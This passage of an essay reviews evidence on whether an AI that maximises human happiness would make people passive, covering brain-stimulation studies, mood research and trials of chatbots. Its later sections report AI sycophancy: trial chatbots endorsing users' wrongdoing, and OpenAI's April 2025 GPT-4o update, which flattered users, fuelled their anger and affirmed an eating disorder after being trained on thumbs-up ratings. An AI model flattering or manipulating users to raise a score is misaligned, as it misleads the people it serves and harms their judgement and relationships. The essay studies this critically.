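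It is also unclear why only half the rats neglected themselves. Those eight all had electrodes in or close to the medial forebrain bundle, a group of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, and none of the others did. The eight had also pressed faster for stimulation from the start. Rossi and Stutz think the strength of the reward explains why some rats neglected themselves, but they acknowledge that they could not separate its effect from that of the electrode's position.

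Even with newer and more precise methods, animals differ in how compulsively they seek direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. In a 2026 experiment, *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, researchers let mice switch on their own dopamine neurons with a laser, then added a foot shock to every third pulse. Some mice carried on despite the shocks, while others quickly cut down.

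### Patients with electrodes

From the 1950s on, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in the brains of psychiatric patients and gave some of them buttons to stimulate themselves. In 1972 he reported on a 24-year-old man known as B-19, whom he was trying to cure of depression and homosexuality. The attempt to change the man's sexuality has made the study notorious. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that B-19 pressed his button about 1,500 times in three hours and protested vigorously when the session ended. According to Heath, B-19 felt pleasure, alertness and warmth. But an earlier report on two other patients, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, concluded that people also stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

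The case of a 48-year-old American woman with chronic pain best fits the fear of stagnation. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes how she received an electrode in the thalamus, a relay station for sensation, and a device that let her adjust the current. She discovered that the stimulation also produced erotic feelings. At worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, and she developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current, although strong stimulation disturbed her heartbeat. Over the last two years she had frequent attacks of anxiety and periods of "virtually complete inactivity". Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length.

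She stopped striving for almost everything else, as premise 3 predicts, but she was not content. At times she begged others to limit her access to the device, and each time she soon demanded it back. Portenoy and colleagues also found that stimulation weakened the left side of her body and impaired her verbal abilities, so some of her inactivity may have had little to do with pleasure. She was also only one patient, with severe pain before the operation, and most people with brain implants have no button for stimulating themselves.

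A 33-year-old German patient came closer to asking for contentment itself. Doctors had placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the reward system, to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes how the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages after a battery change and asked the patient to rate his feelings from 1 to 10.

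| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts. The next day, before going home, the patient said he felt fine but would like to be a little happier over the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, and told him a person should leave room for natural mood swings. The patient gave in, came to a few more checkups and then stopped coming.

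Synofzik discussed the case in a 2012 article with the psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer and the medical ethicist Joseph Fins. They found no convincing objection in principle to raising a healthy person's mood with electrodes, but they saw too much risk and cost and too little evidence of benefit. The equipment cost about $20,000, and the operation and hospital care cost another $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, electrodes are not yet the cheap way to make people content that premise 2 describes.

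Nobody measured whether the patient did less at 4 volts than at 3, so his case provides little direct evidence about striving. The three authors warned that a small change of setting can turn a healthy good mood into hypomania, a state of raised mood and energy in which people typically sleep little and take on too much. Hypomania may ruin someone's life, but it is almost the opposite of apathy.

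Doctors also use stimulation to treat severe depression, and when it works, patients often become more active. The neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano operated on their first such patient in 2003. At 6 volts the woman suddenly felt very calm, which she compared to seeing the first shoots after a long winter, and the feeling vanished when they switched the current off. Mayberg told Nautilus that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0", and that the rest is up to them. She compares the treatment to taking one foot off the brake while the other is on the accelerator. Another of her patients, who had once had an alcohol problem, was idle at home because she expected the electrodes to make her euphoric without any effort. She did nothing but wait until Mayberg explained that no such feeling was coming.

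Unlike Mayberg, Schlaepfer thinks the central symptom of depression is an inability to feel pleasure. He also thinks that desire and enjoyment drive much of what people do. His group in Bonn therefore stimulates the medial forebrain bundle, where Rossi and Stutz's self-starving rats had their electrodes. He reports that too strong a current has at worst given patients a tingling feeling, as if they had drunk too much coffee. The comparison with the rats is loose, because the species, currents and settings differ. But his patients also received stimulation without having to work for it, and the aim was for them to want more from life.

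### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued for decades that a rat pressing a lever 2,000 times an hour is not necessarily enjoying itself. In *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being* (2011), Berridge and Kringelbach divide reward into three parts. Liking is the pleasure itself, wanting is the motivation to get the reward, and learning is the set of associations and predictions built on past rewards. The three usually occur together, as when a hungry person wants a meal, enjoys it and remembers the restaurant, but partly different brain systems produce them.

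Researchers study liking in animals by watching their faces. Newborn babies put out their tongues and lick their lips at a sweet taste, and gape and shake their heads at a bitter one. Apes, monkeys and rats do much the same. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used these expressions to test whether electrically stimulating the hypothalamus makes food taste better to rats. The stimulation made the rats eat at least four times as much as usual, but they showed no more signs of enjoying a sweet taste. If anything, they showed more of the gaping and head-shaking that a bitter taste causes.

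Animals can also like a reward without being motivated to seek it. Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine neurons in rats' reward systems, leaving about 1% of the normal dopamine level. The rats' faces showed that they liked sweetness as much as before, but rats with such damage make no effort to eat and will starve beside food unless someone feeds them. People with Parkinson's disease also lose much of their dopamine, yet they still rate sweet tastes as normally pleasant. On high doses of drugs that imitate dopamine, some begin to gamble, shop or pursue hobbies compulsively, typically without reporting intense pleasure.

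Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes an experiment on people that supports the same conclusion. Researchers showed thirsty volunteers happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice, then offered them a fruit drink. Those who had seen happy faces poured more, drank more and would pay more for it, and angry faces had the opposite effect. Neither group reported any change of mood, so wanting can evidently rise or fall without any feeling that the person can report.

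Berridge also separates this urgent kind of wanting from what he calls cognitive desire, a considered wish to reach some goal. Portenoy's patient expressed such a wish when she begged for help in keeping away from the device, but the urge had overcome it by the time she demanded the device back. A happiness-maximising AI that treated her demands as a sign of happiness would have turned up the current.

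Electrodes in different parts of the brain probably do different things, and some probably produce real pleasure. If Berridge is right that the electrodes in these rats and patients mostly produced wanting, their behaviour doesn't show what happy creatures do. But B-19 reported pleasure, and Synofzik's patient is stronger evidence against Berridge's view, since he smiled broadly, said it was like being high on drugs and lost all his anxiety at 4 volts. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that people may mistake a surge of wanting for pleasure, because it makes everything around them more attractive. That may explain the frantic pressing, but it doesn't easily explain why a man would report complete relief.

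This separation changes what premise 3 has to claim. The rats that lost their dopamine are the closest laboratory equivalent to a man like Martin, who enjoys what comes to him in his garden and pursues nothing. But they stopped trying because they had lost the capacity to want, not because they were satisfied. Severe depression can also sap the will to act, in people who are miserable. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* contrasts such patients with animals working for stimulation, including a macaque that would not let go of its switch until a mechanic rigged up an aircraft's landing-gear motor to pull it away. Feeling good or bad therefore does not determine whether an animal or person strives, and a machine whose goal was to make people idle would have to reduce their wanting as well as make them feel good.

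A happiness-maximising AI might still reduce people's motivation if its score counted unmet wants as a fault, because doing so would raise the score. People might go on enjoying sweet tastes and sunshine without noticing any loss. The rat studies suggest that enjoyment without motivation is biologically possible, but that people in this state would need looking after.

### A woman without anxiety

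Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, feels almost no pain or anxiety and leads an active life. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) traced her condition to a small missing stretch of DNA near the gene for FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. Anandamide is one of the body's own cannabis-like substances, and she has unusually high levels of it. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) then studied how the missing stretch has its effects.

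Cameron's case is a good counterexample to the idea that people act only to escape discomfort. By Kant's reasoning about his contented shepherds, a woman who hardly worries should have had little reason to act. Her biology also fits the distinction between wanting and liking. Berridge and Kringelbach report that substances like anandamide can strengthen liking when they act on certain small areas of a rat's brain. This is not enough to conclude that Cameron enjoys life more than other people, but nothing suggests that her condition has damaged her capacity to want things.

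Cameron is only one person, so her case cannot show how common it would be to be both calm and active as she is. She has also had her condition all her life and had decades to learn to manage without the usual warnings, whereas an AI might remove anxiety overnight from people who had always relied on it. And people who feel no pain or anxiety may still have unmet wants, such as a holiday or a better garden. Her case therefore supports Pearce's hope that people could be free of suffering and remain motivated, but it does not show what would happen to somebody who wanted nothing.

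### Moods and chores

Most people are moderately happy most of the time. Berridge and Kringelbach note that about 80% rate their current mood as positive, typically 6 or 7 on a 10-point scale with 5 as neutral. To find out what people do when they are in a good mood, researchers use experience sampling, in which phone prompts at intervals have people report what they are doing and how they feel.

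Maxime Taquet and colleagues used this method in 2016 to test whether people's mood at one moment predicts what they do next. They followed more than 28,000 people for an average of 27 days. People tended to turn to pleasant activities such as sport when they felt bad, and to useful but less pleasant ones such as housework when they felt good. *Savoring the present* calls the idea behind this the hedonic flexibility principle, and mentions a similar finding about company. People sought out pleasant companions when they felt low, and were more willing to be alone or put up with duller company when they felt well.

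On this evidence, a good mood seems to make people more willing to do things that benefit them later. A cellist may be more likely to practise her scales if she comes home cheerful, and to go out with friends if she comes home miserable. This is the opposite of premise 3 as it applies to everyday happiness. The study doesn't prove that the good mood caused the choice, since people may feel better at the times of day when they would do the chores anyway. But it suggests that an AI would not make people idle by keeping them reasonably cheerful.

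A good mood can help people take on worthwhile but less pleasant tasks, but this benefit is lost if they never take them on. A machine that maximised mood might discourage them from doing so. Each time a cellist gives up a pleasant evening to practise scales, her mood drops a little, and a system that scored her mood every hour could raise the score by steering her towards something more pleasant.

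Exploration is similarly linked to good moods. In a 2020 study, Aaron Heller and colleagues tracked the movements of people in New York and Miami by phone and asked them how they felt. People reported better moods on days when their movements were more varied. The link was stronger in people whose brain scans showed closer coordination between the hippocampus, which helps to register new places, and the striatum, which handles reward. Variety may cheer people up, cheerful people may go out more, and quite possibly both are true. Under any of these explanations, happiness and exploration go together, at least within a single day.

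*Doing well-being* cites a review of eight studies in which varied activities made people happier when spread over a longer period, such as a day, but less happy when crammed into an hour. An AI that used novelty to make people happier would therefore have to leave long gaps between its interventions.

### Satisfaction, sales and symphonies

Premise 3 is about permanent contentment rather than momentary moods. In 2007, Shigehiro Oishi, Ed Diener and Richard Lucas examined more lasting differences in happiness, using large international surveys and studies that followed people over many years. The happiest people did best in close relationships and volunteer work, but income, education and political participation were highest among people slightly below the top of the happiness scale.

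Berridge and Kringelbach cite this as a sign that scores above 8 out of 10 "may actually impede" success in life. This is plausible, because somebody who rates her life 10 out of 10 has little reason to change jobs, go back to college or campaign against the government. It would be a mild form of what premise 3 predicts, and it is the best evidence for the premise among ordinary people. However, people who care more about their friends than their careers may be both happier and poorer, without the happiness having made them poorer. Some of the top scorers may also tick the highest number on any questionnaire. Even if the effect is real, the differences in conventional success are small. The happiest people were still working and voting, and they were giving more of their time to others.

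It is hard to tell from surveys like these whether happiness changes how much people do, because success also makes people happy. Clément Bellet, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and George Ward asked sales staff at British Telecom's 11 call centres every week for six months how happy they were, and compared the answers with the company's records. They used local weather to separate the effect of mood on sales from the effect of sales on mood. Gloomy weather outside a call centre lowers the mood of its staff, but it should make little difference to customers telephoning from all over the country.

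Happier call-centre staff made more calls per hour, kept more closely to their schedules and turned more of their calls into sales, though they did not work longer hours or take fewer breaks. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys provide, but it concerns a rather special kind of effort. A cheerful voice helps to sell broadband, the company had already set the goals, and the staff had to be there anyway. The staff did not have to think of anything new to attempt, and a contented society might well keep up routine work like this while it stopped producing new creative work.

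The economist Karol Borowiecki analysed the language of about 1,400 letters by Mozart, Beethoven and Liszt to estimate how each composer felt in each year of his life, then compared these estimates with the music he wrote. As expected, the estimates fell with illness and the death of relatives and rose with professional success. Borowiecki concluded that negative emotions caused the composers to produce more outstanding music.

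This finding gives some quantitative support to the old idea of the suffering artist, but it deserves some caution. The study covered only three composers, all of them famous, so it could not include unhappy musicians who gave up composing. Letters are also an uncertain guide to a composer's feelings. Mozart, for example, wrote a number of his to ask for money, which gave him a reason to sound unhappy. The finding doesn't conflict with the one from the call centres, since a low mood may slow down someone who has to be pleasant on the telephone all day and yet lead someone else to compose. If the link between unhappiness and composing holds more widely, an AI that removed grief and disappointment could deprive listeners of some great music even while it made most workers more productive. Whether the composers would also be worse off depends on the theory of wellbeing one accepts.

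### Beyond the usual range

In all the daily-life and workplace studies, people's happiness rose and fell with what happened to them. They could expect their mood to change again, and they still had plenty of unmet wants. A happiness-maximising AI would try to remove these features by holding people at the top of the scale whatever they did. A trend observed between 5 and 8 is not guaranteed to continue when everyone stays at 10, and the small dip that Oishi and his colleagues found near the top gives some reason to think it might not.

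The evidence about more extreme states comes from animals and a few very ill people, and it is mixed. When animals or patients had to work for stimulation, some of them neglected nearly everything else, but rats that received it free still worked for food. For obvious ethical reasons, no study has given a group of healthy people intense pleasure with no conditions attached and tracked what they did over the following years.

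A trial on individuals also could not show how a whole society would behave. Portenoy's patient eventually got help because her family, who had no electrodes, pressed her to go to hospital. If everyone she knew had been using the same kind of device, it is not clear that anyone would have noticed she needed help.

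## Controlled trials of AI systems that please their users

Several research teams have paid thousands of people to talk to chatbots. Their trials test something close to the gentle version of the stagnation argument, in which a program keeps its users pleased. People usually felt better during or just after the conversations, but their general wellbeing seldom improved over the following weeks. Flattery also left them slightly less satisfied with the other people in their lives.

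In a randomised trial, chance decides who talks to which chatbot, so a difference between the groups at the end is probably due to the chatbot rather than the kind of person who chooses to use it. Researchers often express this difference as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). A *d* of 0.2 is considered small. It means the average person in the higher-scoring group outscores about 58% of the lower-scoring group.

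These trials lasted between a few minutes and six weeks, so they can't show the effects of being flattered daily by a program for ten years. Surveys can cover longer periods, but they make it harder to tell cause from effect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the chatbot service Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship with lower wellbeing. But only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second questionnaire, and all of them had chosen how much to use the service. Like the electrode studies, trials of individuals can't show how a whole society would change.

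### Mood and loneliness

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared talking to a chatbot with writing a journal. The 334 people in the chatbot group had three conversations of about five minutes each. The 193 people in the journaling group wrote for about a minute on each of twelve topics, which included gratitude, regret and a time when they had felt depressed. Everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 100 after each conversation or entry. The chatbot users rated themselves happier (*d* of roughly 0.5), and the gap was widest for the most painful topics.

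The chatbot echoed each person's mood but was nearly always a little more cheerful. When people talked about something painful, their messages became more cheerful too, while on pleasant topics their tone became slightly less cheerful as the conversation went on. A program like this seems to help most when people have something to recover from. Heffner and colleagues could partly predict people's happiness from how far the tone of their messages exceeded a starting expectation, which is close to Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness.

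The two groups' opening messages were similar in length and tone, so the groups probably began in similar moods. But the chatbot users spent about five times as long on each topic, so part of their advantage may have come from having more time to get over a bad memory. The ratings also came straight after the conversations, so they don't measure how people felt the next day.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session, and on most days they were less lonely than a control group. They had also underestimated how much the chatbot would help. But the control group also became less lonely during the week, so taking part in a study may account for some of the improvement.

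The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites evidence that an AI companion relieves loneliness better than journaling or watching YouTube, and about as well as talking to a human stranger. In a longer trial at the University of British Columbia, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting another new student every day, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot helped no more than the journal.

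This comparison slightly favoured the human. According to the review, the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Even so, a fellow student can become a friend to spend time with in person, which may be why two weeks of texting one helped when a chatbot's sympathy over the same period did not.

The best evidence of a lasting benefit comes from a six-week study that the review also cites. College students who used a wellness companion app improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who did not get the app. However, the app was designed to improve their wellbeing, not just to please them, and the comparison group had no substitute activity that might have raised their hopes in the same way.

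In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 British adults talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 60% of the control group. Talking about a problem temporarily lowered people's wellbeing, but the two groups no longer differed by the follow-up. People whose chatbot knew their personal details reported higher wellbeing than those who got less tailored advice.

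Everyone in this trial talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped. But measuring an AI's success by people's mood straight after each conversation would have given it an incentive to steer them away from discussing their marriage and towards a hobby such as stamp collecting.

### Liking less and wanting more

Berridge separated liking from wanting in rats. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar split in people who talk to a friendly chatbot. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal activity. Adding the whole vector made the model joke, express feelings, claim experiences of its own and show interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal.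 The researchers also used smaller doses, which gave them five versions in all.

The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version of the AI system, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or government policy. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

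In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points, partly because the warm versions had become less appealing and partly because people had come to like the cold ones more than they did at first. Over the month, conversations with the warm versions left people in a better mood by 2.5 points, and this benefit faded too.

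People's attachment grew over time. On average, users of the warm versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and the difference widened each week. They were also more interested in having an AI companion in future, by about 6 points. Yet the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection. People who had discussed personal matters finished with very slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

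About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that this happens to one more person for every 23 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about personal matters. But 45% came to both want and like the chatbot more, as one would expect of an ordinary pleasure.

The main measure of wanting was sadness at the end of a conversation, which rose most in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. People may be sad to lose something they enjoy without feeling compelled to use it. The researchers also fixed the length of the conversations, so the trial could not show whether attached users would neglect other activities. The trial supports the worry that people may keep returning to a program that no longer gives them much, but these users' attachment was far milder than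 the compulsive self-stimulation of Portenoy's patient.

Adding the full vector made the model so warm that it put people off. They most liked, and became most attached to, a version with half the vector added. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was a little over half as warm as that version. A developer who judged models by first impressions would therefore have a reason to make them warmer. That reason would be weaker after a month of use, unless the developer measured success by how much people wanted to come back.

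*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, found less evidence that warmth causes harm. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject the person liked.

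Users of the engaging voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than users of text, after allowing for time spent. The advantages of voice shrank or disappeared among people who used it for longer each day. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than conversations on subjects of their choice. Across all the groups, people became a little less lonely and saw a little less of other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so these overall changes may have come from holidays or the time of year.

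The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on ChatGPT, and they socialised less. Although the trial was randomised, this is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. The researchers adjusted for each person's initial loneliness, but someone whose partner moved out in the second week would probably have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more. Use was also light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day overall and 28 minutes for the heaviest user.

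### Flattery and other people

A flattering program might affect users' friendships by persuading them they have done nothing wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common such flattery was. They gave 11 leading models requests for advice, accounts of quarrels and descriptions of harmful acts. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did.

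The researchers then asked 800 Americans to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. Half got a sycophantic version, which endorsed people's actions about as often as the commercial models did. On a seven-point scale, this group felt about one point more in the right than the other half, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the advice 9% better and were 13% more likely to say they would use the system again.

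In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong. They read either a flattering or a critical reply, then wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a critical one. Flattery had just as strong an effect when people believed a machine had written it, although they trusted the machine less than a human.

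This looks like premise 3 on a small scale. Making up after a quarrel takes effort, and people who no longer felt they had anything to put right were less willing to try. But the result covers only what people intended to do after one conversation, not what they later did. In the real quarrels, some of those who refused to apologise may also have been right.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the researchers compared the approving chatbot with one that disapproved. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, they instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference may therefore come from people apologising because the critical version shamed them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people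 tended to take neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral version of the AI, which presented several points of view without taking sides. In a preliminary experiment with 391 people, users felt that the sycophantic version gave them more emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and did more for their self-esteem (*d* = 0.73) than the neutral one. They rated the two about equally for practical information, so the comparison comes close to separating the effect of being pleased from the effect of being helped.

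The main trial ran for three weeks with 1,364 Americans. Some had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had none. The researchers chose topics where encouragement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People felt better after talking to the sycophantic version and felt that it understood them, but their emotional wellbeing was no different from that of people who used the other two versions.

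They did become less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 out of 7 instead of 5.70 (*d* = 0.20). They spent as much time with other people as before, but enjoyed it a little less. Their preference for asking friends and family for advice rather than the chatbot was also 0.37 points weaker than in the neutral group. In a separate experiment with 592 people, one flattering conversation made participants expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them (*d* = 0.18). They also felt that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26).

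Ibrahim and colleagues think people compare their friends with the chatbot. Users of the neutral version rated people 0.56 points higher than the chatbot at understanding them, but with the sycophantic version the gap was only 0.13 points. The smaller gap statistically accounted for much of the drop in social satisfaction. In the terms of Dubey and colleagues' simulations, the sycophantic chatbot had raised people's aspiration level for companionship.

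If so, instead of making these people content, flattery made them want friends who understand them without any effort, which few friends can do. An agent in Dubey's simulations would respond to this disappointment by looking elsewhere, and a person might look for better friends or go back to the program. When 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was most useful.

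Flattered users were more inclined than the others to act on the chatbot's advice, whereas the stagnation argument predicts that they would become passive. Many of them were considering something unwise, so acting may have been worse for them than doing nothing. The trial didn't measure work or ambition, so it doesn't show whether a cellist who is told every evening that she plays beautifully would stop practising.

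Regular use of a chatbot may change people even if it isn't personalised. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots had information about the user from a questionnaire or earlier conversations, and others had none. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it had this information. Asking an AI for advice also affected how willing people said they were to ask other people.

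### Being helped and giving up

A program that does the cellist's practice schedule, tuning and fingering for her may weaken her efforts even if it never compliments her. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether help has this effect in three experiments with 1,222 people. Participants worked through fractions or reading questions, and some could use OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fractions experiments, the model already had the solution to each problem, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone, with no penalty for skipping a problem or getting it wrong.

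After the researchers had excluded people who failed basic checks, these were the average results on the last three problems:

| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

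In the original fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. People with the AI could pass this test without understanding fractions, so the AI group probably kept more weak students. In the repeat, everyone took a short test alone beforehand, and the control group also had a sidebar that later vanished. The difference in solving became much smaller (*d* = 0.20), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. Skipping differed clearly in the reading experiment (*d* = 0.42), but that experiment was the smallest of the three.

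There is fairly good evidence that people do worse on their own just after an AI has helped them, and weaker evidence that they give up more readily. Giving up didn't reduce the participants' pay, and someone who has just lost a tool that does fractions instantly may reasonably see little point in doing three more by hand. Each experiment took about 15 minutes, and the participants weren't tested again the next day.

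Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Instant answers may change how long people think a problem should take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive, which Liu and colleagues compare to hedonic adaptation. People who never struggle with a problem may also not learn how much they can do. Neither explanation requires anyone to be content. If the first is right, the AI users gave up because work had become less satisfying by comparison, much as Ibrahim's participants became less satisfied with their friends. This cause of idleness differs from the one in premise 3, and it could arise even with an AI designed only to be useful.

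The kind of help seems to matter. In the repeated fractions experiment, people who mostly asked for answers later skipped 13% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations skipped 5%, slightly fewer than the control group. The two groups had scored about the same on the pretest, but they chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in which practising mathematics with GPT-4 left high-school students worse at working alone. A version designed to guide students did less harm.

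A developer could therefore build an assistant that sometimes withholds the answer. But scoring the assistant on immediate satisfaction would do little to encourage this, since 61% of the AI users in the repeated experiment said they had mainly wanted answers.

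## Evidence from deployed systems tuned to approval or attention

Several companies have tuned their products to signals they took to indicate satisfaction, such as a thumbs-up on an answer or a comment under a post. No company has released an AI that maximises human happiness, but these products, which hundreds of millions of people use, are the closest everyday equivalent to the machine in premise 1 of the stagnation argument.

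Data from ordinary use can reveal things that controlled trials miss. In a trial, researchers decide how the chatbot behaves and pay people to talk to it. A company instead tunes its chatbot to keep customers, who bring their own problems to it. The larger number of conversations also makes rare harms visible. If one conversation in 1,300 goes badly wrong, a trial with 1,000 conversations has nearly an even chance of including none. But data from ordinary use usually lack a randomly chosen comparison group, so it is hard to tell what the product caused.

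### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the change within days because it had made the model flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. After training a model on examples of ideal answers, OpenAI trains it further by reinforcement learning, scoring its responses with several reward signals for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

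The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed the model's memory of users and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the cellist asks whether she is ready to audition for an orchestra. An honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If ratings make up a fifth of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall, at 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up two-fifths, the flattering reply scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.8. Training would then favour flattery, although the main signal still counts for more than the ratings and nobody at the company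 wanted this result.

OpenAI found that the new model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it supplied. A happiness maximiser would not behave this way, because someone may press thumbs-up when a chatbot confirms their anger and still stay angry. The ratings were a poor measure of users' feelings as well as of their longer-term interests.

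OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and no other test before release measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update. The user trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped to train the model, so a model that had learned to earn undeserved approval would do well on it.

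The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat personality and honesty problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good, and to take testers' impressions more seriously. It also planned to let some volunteers try new models early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

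Long-term satisfaction is probably a better signal, since it would register the regret of a cellist who auditioned too soon. But it is open to the problem Carroll and colleagues identified. The cellist might be satisfied a year later either because she passed the audition or because the chatbot talked her out of wanting to play in an orchestra.

The correction was quick partly because the flattery was so crude that users complained publicly. Milder flattery might not provoke complaints, since a small majority of people in Ibrahim and colleagues' blind comparison preferred the sycophantic chatbot.

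### Claude conversations that put users' judgement at risk

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for less obvious harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. This definition resembles Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed and autonomous, but the paper applies it to single conversations instead of whole lives.

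A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the risk of disempowerment. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model rated the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The larger model also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude wrote.

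| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe risk | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
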